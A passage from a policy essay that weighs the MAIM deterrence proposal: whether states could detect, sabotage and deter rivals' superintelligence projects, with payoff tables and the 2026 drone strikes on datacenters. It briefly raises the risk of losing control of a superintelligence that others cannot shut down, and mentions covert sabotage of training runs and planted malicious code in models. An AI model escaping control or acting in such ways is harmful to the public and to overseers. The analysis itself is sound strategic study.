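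An algorithm is harder still to observe, because it exists in computer files and in researchers' heads. Outsiders can read what a company publishes, but they need spies or informants to learn the rest, and a spy who understands a new architecture well enough to judge its importance can probably help his own country copy it. Following Arnold's advice to track algorithms would therefore worsen the espionage problem he describes. Even METR's investigation inside Anthropic left a wide range of estimates of the company's speedup, and a hostile intelligence service would usually have less information.

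People may be the best source of information on projects that leave few physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs could work even if a country split its AI development among small clusters, because a very decentralized network would probably need many accomplices. This is a decent answer to Arnold's worry about decentralization, but it works less well in countries like China, where the state has few limits on how it watches potential informants.

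### Whether threats can win inspections

MAIM needs inspections because outside observation falls short, and its supporters hope to get them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular because a state can't tell when to carry out the threat without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure. To escape the circle, he says, the state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that the threatened states would have reason to resist the blackmail. Anything a rival disclosed under such pressure would also need the utmost scrutiny.

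The circle is not quite closed, because a state can threaten on the basis of suspicion. In the illustration, a harmless project has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm and therefore an attack. Its government has a good reason to let inspectors in if it believes a clean inspection will keep it safe. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a similar sequence, in which deterrence can begin with what states can do on their own and mature into international verification. But the first threats would then be based on the worst information. Even an innocent government also has reasons to refuse inspections, since inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn where to attack.

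In reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that without cooperation, rational states would escalate early or by mistake even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM lowers the risk through continuing talks, an agreed escalation ladder, and transparency and verification measures. Arnold does not appear to have published a response.

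Hendrycks and Khoja are right that Arnold never compares MAIM with a race without its rules. Spies would be just as poorly informed in that race, and governments would have no agreed way to explain a cloud computing project. But poor information does more harm when governments have plans to act on it. Mazarr observes that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, preparing for sabotage could bring on some of the danger that Hendrycks and Khoja consider inevitable.

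MAIM also encourages states to make sabotage easier and safer by improving cyberattacks and building datacenters far from cities. Each mistaken attack would do less damage, but there could be more of them. If the loss from an attack in the illustration were 10 instead of 20, the government would attack once the chance of a real threat reached 10%. It would then act on warnings from an intelligence service with a false alarm rate of 35%.

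The benefits of transparency come mostly with the more cooperative version of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work since their original proposal gives an "early yet promising picture" of how verification could work. Koopmanschap and Barten partly support this. They think states could monitor declared chips and track new ones, and that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which MAIM would require.

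Good monitoring could also make the last stage of the race more dangerous. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) models two players racing to deploy human-level AI when the winner takes nearly everything and a failure would ruin both. While monitoring shows that the rival is far behind, the leader can slow down for safety. But once it shows that the leader is close to success, the player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits, so that coming second is less disastrous.

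Tan's players can only wait or deploy, while under MAIM the state that is behind can also attack. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear powers would be most likely to risk war if a rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Transparency would therefore protect many harmless projects from attack but make an attack on a dangerous one more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept this, since the certainty of a response is supposed to deter states from pursuing such a project.

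Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing about what a government should infer when a rival refuses to open up. They say that if the rival hardens its projects and rejects demands for transparency despite mild sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure as a defensive measure, and publicly pledge not to attack China's. If Washington took his advice and Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, Beijing would count the precautions as evidence of a bid for dominance.

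## Whether sabotage would work and whether it would deter

Once a government has caught its rival crossing a red line, it still has to be able to stop the project and willing to try. These are the fourth and fifth conditions on Abecassis's checklist. The last two, potency and responsiveness to costs and benefits, concern the state being deterred.

### How much an attack could destroy

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before training finished. They also save copies of the model as they go, so if they notice a week later that someone has corrupted the run, they can go back to the last good copy and lose about a week of work.

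Attacks on hardware have trouble reaching enough of it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips vary in make and are spread across many datacenters and operators, and an operator who notices an attack can cut the power before it spreads. Abecassis expects missiles and drones to have the same problem. Mazarr, recalling *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the critique he wrote with Rehman and Mueller, says that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

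Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, which simulate an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. The exercises are also weak evidence of what sabotage could achieve, because whoever runs a game presumably has to decide how much damage each attack does.

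Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much more fragile than this. They point to the size and cost of frontier datacenters, and to the supply chains for the best hardware, which powerful states could block for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and effort it needs for the race.

The supply chain matters most here because it determines how fast a country recovers from an attack. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, next year's deliveries will equal everything it owns today. Even if an attack destroyed the entire stock, the country would be back at its present level in a year, and if the attack destroyed half, in about seven months. For the damage to last much longer, the attacker would have to stop new chips from arriving. Since Taiwan makes most of the best ones, that would probably mean a much wider conflict.

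Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely say that it had, and the United States might then not trust the model with military work. Saved copies wouldn't solve this problem if developers didn't know which ones were clean. China would then have removed the military advantage it fears without destroying any datacenters.

### Strikes on datacenters in 2026

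Recent wars provide some evidence about physical attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure and calls it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately. Amazon said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). In September, the company concluded it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

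In October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, after Russia had struck datacenters in Ukraine. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the attack on the largest site, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, knocked parts of it offline. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes a series of strikes that appeared to target Russia's AI plans. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russia back further, because Yandex's supercomputers use American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

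Hendrycks and Khoja are clearly right that datacenters are vulnerable, since drones reached large sites in three countries. The aftermath fits Abecassis's view better, although Amazon's customers are a poor guide to how fast an AI project would recover. A bank can move its records to another region, but a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Russia has struggled to replace its chips partly because of sanctions, which the United States would not face.

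The strikes may also have affected AI projects they did not hit. Iran had threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles, and the plan is now reportedly under review. Insurance for such sites in the Gulf has become more expensive. This is some evidence that the risk of attack can discourage construction, at least where private investors can build elsewhere.

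### Fear of retaliation

Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked these datacenters. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. Russia is nuclear-armed, but it had invaded Ukraine more than four years before Ukraine's strike.

Wildeford and Delaney think this fear could keep a state from carrying out its threat. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as a vague red line that works. If it does work, it also discourages Chinese cyberattacks on American AI companies, which supports the objection. An attack on one company's training run would do far less damage than an attack on the power grid, but Beijing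 can't be sure where the threshold lies.

Missiles would be even riskier. Delaney notes that if China launched long-range missiles at the United States, Washington would seemingly have no way of knowing they were non-nuclear. He also thinks a government that expects to catch up, or to steal the leading models, may see no need to take such risks.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, and that norms will change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defense. Norms have changed since Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world saw missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable.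 But even though militaries routinely prepare attacks, launching one on a nuclear power is a decision for the head of government.

Abecassis thinks an escalation ladder might help, because each small attack shows some determination and makes the next threat easier to believe. This could be useful to China. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

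### Whether the target has to know who attacked

Wildeford and Delaney object that an AI-run cyberattack could be hard to attribute, because it could imitate another country's code and methods or come from a swarm of AIs with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, which holds up well for denial. A company whose training runs keep failing gets no closer to superintelligence, whether or not it knows who is responsible. Anonymity also helps with the previous condition, because an attacker who can't be identified has less reason to fear retaliation.

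Early attacks on the escalation ladder serve as messages, so the target has to know who sent them in order to negotiate. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russia did so anonymously and the United States blamed China, a deal with China wouldn't end the attacks, and retaliation would hit the wrong country.

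Iran's strikes worked as a message partly because Iran publicized them. RUSI thinks they served mostly as a warning to everyone who supports American military power. Iran's Revolutionary Guard discussed them with state media, and an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies. A state practicing MAIM could instead admit a cyberattack privately to the rival government, which could then back down without public humiliation. But the attacker would lose its anonymity and again have full reason to fear retaliation. A state that launched a missile strike would have little hope of staying anonymous anyway.

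### Why delay may not be enough

The sixth condition, potency, depends on what the racing state expects to gain. Suppose reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government, a sabotaged project leaves it 20 worse off, and sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. Racing is worth, on average, 100(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 100 − 120*p*, and the threat deters only if holding back is worth more.

| Value of holding back | How often sabotage must succeed to deter |
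|---|---|
| 10 | More than 75% of the time |
| 0 | More than 83% of the time |
| −20 | No success rate is enough |
| −30 | No success rate is enough |

If the government expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, holding back could be worth −30. Racing would be worth −20 even if sabotage were certain, so in that case the government would do better to race.

In a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival destroy it. The row for −20 represents this case. If the two losses are equal, any chance of success makes racing the better choice. The losses are probably less equal than they claim, since a country that holds back keeps its datacenters and can still use them for ordinary AI. If a rival's restraint makes holding back worth 10, sabotage has to succeed only 75% of the time.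 A promise of mutual restraint could therefore strengthen deterrence as much as a considerable improvement in sabotage would.

The table also assumes that successful sabotage ends the project. If the project recovers and is still worth 30 after the delay and damage, racing is worth at least 30 however often sabotage succeeds. The threat then can't deter a government that values holding back at 0. This is essentially Abecassis's objection. A state that hopes for lasting dominance, or fears domination by someone else, won't give up just because sabotage might delay it.

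However, how much a delay hurts a country depends on how far behind its rival is. China is perhaps months behind the United States, so a six-month delay could erase the American lead and most of the incentive to race. Repeated sabotage by both sides might keep them roughly level, as in the tabletop exercises. Neither would dominate for a while, but both would still be moving toward superintelligence.

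If sabotage alone is too weak, the deterring state can threaten something worse. Suppose holding back is worth −30 to the racing state, and the extra punishment happens only if sabotage succeeds, because a state that gets superintelligence first could block the attack, as Mazarr expects. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the punishment has to lower the racing state's payoff by about 25 to deter it. If sabotage works half the time, that figure rises to 140, which is more than winning is worth. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks outside AI or even general hostilities, which moves it from denial to punishment and makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. It also makes the threat less credible, because a government that hesitates to sabotage a datacenter will hesitate even more to start a war over one.

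### Leaders who fear losses

Abecassis thinks sabotage might deter more than these averages suggest, because governments are often risk-averse. If losing a huge investment or setting off a conflict is likely enough, leaders may hold back even when racing has the higher expected value. In the example, a government that counts losses double and values holding back at 0 gives up racing once sabotage succeeds 71% of the time, instead of 83%.

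But when holding back is also a loss, counting losses double doubles that loss too. A government that valued holding back at −30 now values it at −60, and no sabotage success rate deters it. So caution helps MAIM if leaders think they can safely stay where they are, but hurts it if they think they are losing. Abecassis doubts that either power would accept inferiority, and adds that fear, ambition and domestic politics can push leaders into risks they would normally avoid. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and a government may let them continue because it worries that intervening would hurt its chance of winning.

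Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe. Even if one did, they argue, MAIM would still be useful. Threats against especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could steer the state toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend resources protecting its projects, whether or not anyone attacked, which would leave less for research. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but that is a much weaker result than deterrence. The added protection would also make projects harder to sabotage later.

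### Delaney's estimates

In December 2025, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

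By Delaney's own definitions, the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months is 42%, not the 25% he presents, because his second estimate already includes a delay of that length. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17% is the most worrying case, in which China has attacked and the United States refuses to back down.

The estimates provide little information about deterrence in Abecassis's sense, because Delaney's second step requires attacks to cause a delay, while perfect deterrence means that nobody attacks. Six months is also a low threshold for a proposal meant to hold off superintelligence for years.

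### Keeping datacenters vulnerable or protecting them

MAIM works better if datacenters stay easy to attack, and its supporters would keep them that way. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if new methods let them spread AI development across many sites. States might do this by agreeing to keep their computing power concentrated.

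Mazarr proposes the opposite in his 2026 alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would watch its rivals' progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind, but its main effort would go into resilience. That includes protecting AI infrastructure, power grids, computer networks and the country's ability to recover from disasters. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side gaining by striking first. He wants attacks on AI programs to be similarly unrewarding.

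Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive option, in which the United States hardens and hides its projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

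Resilience would make a preventive war less tempting, but it would also remove the restraint MAIM is supposed to provide. If a company loses control of a superintelligence inside a well-protected datacenter, other countries will find it harder to shut the system down. Mazarr expects gradual progress, so he can accept this more easily than Hendrycks can. If an intelligence recursion produces a sudden leap, promises not to attack and better disaster planning won't do much to stop it.

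Keeping datacenters vulnerable has become harder to justify since the strikes of 2026, because a datacenter that China can sabotage may also be one that Iran can hit with a cheap drone. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Amazon's customers to press for assurances against similar strikes, and says that neither Amazon nor its competitors in the Gulf can reasonably give them. Companies and governments therefore have good reasons, unrelated to any bid for dominance, to protect datacenters. An agreement against fortifying datacenters would have to allow defenses against drones and terrorists but ban those that would stop a superpower, and many measures help against both.
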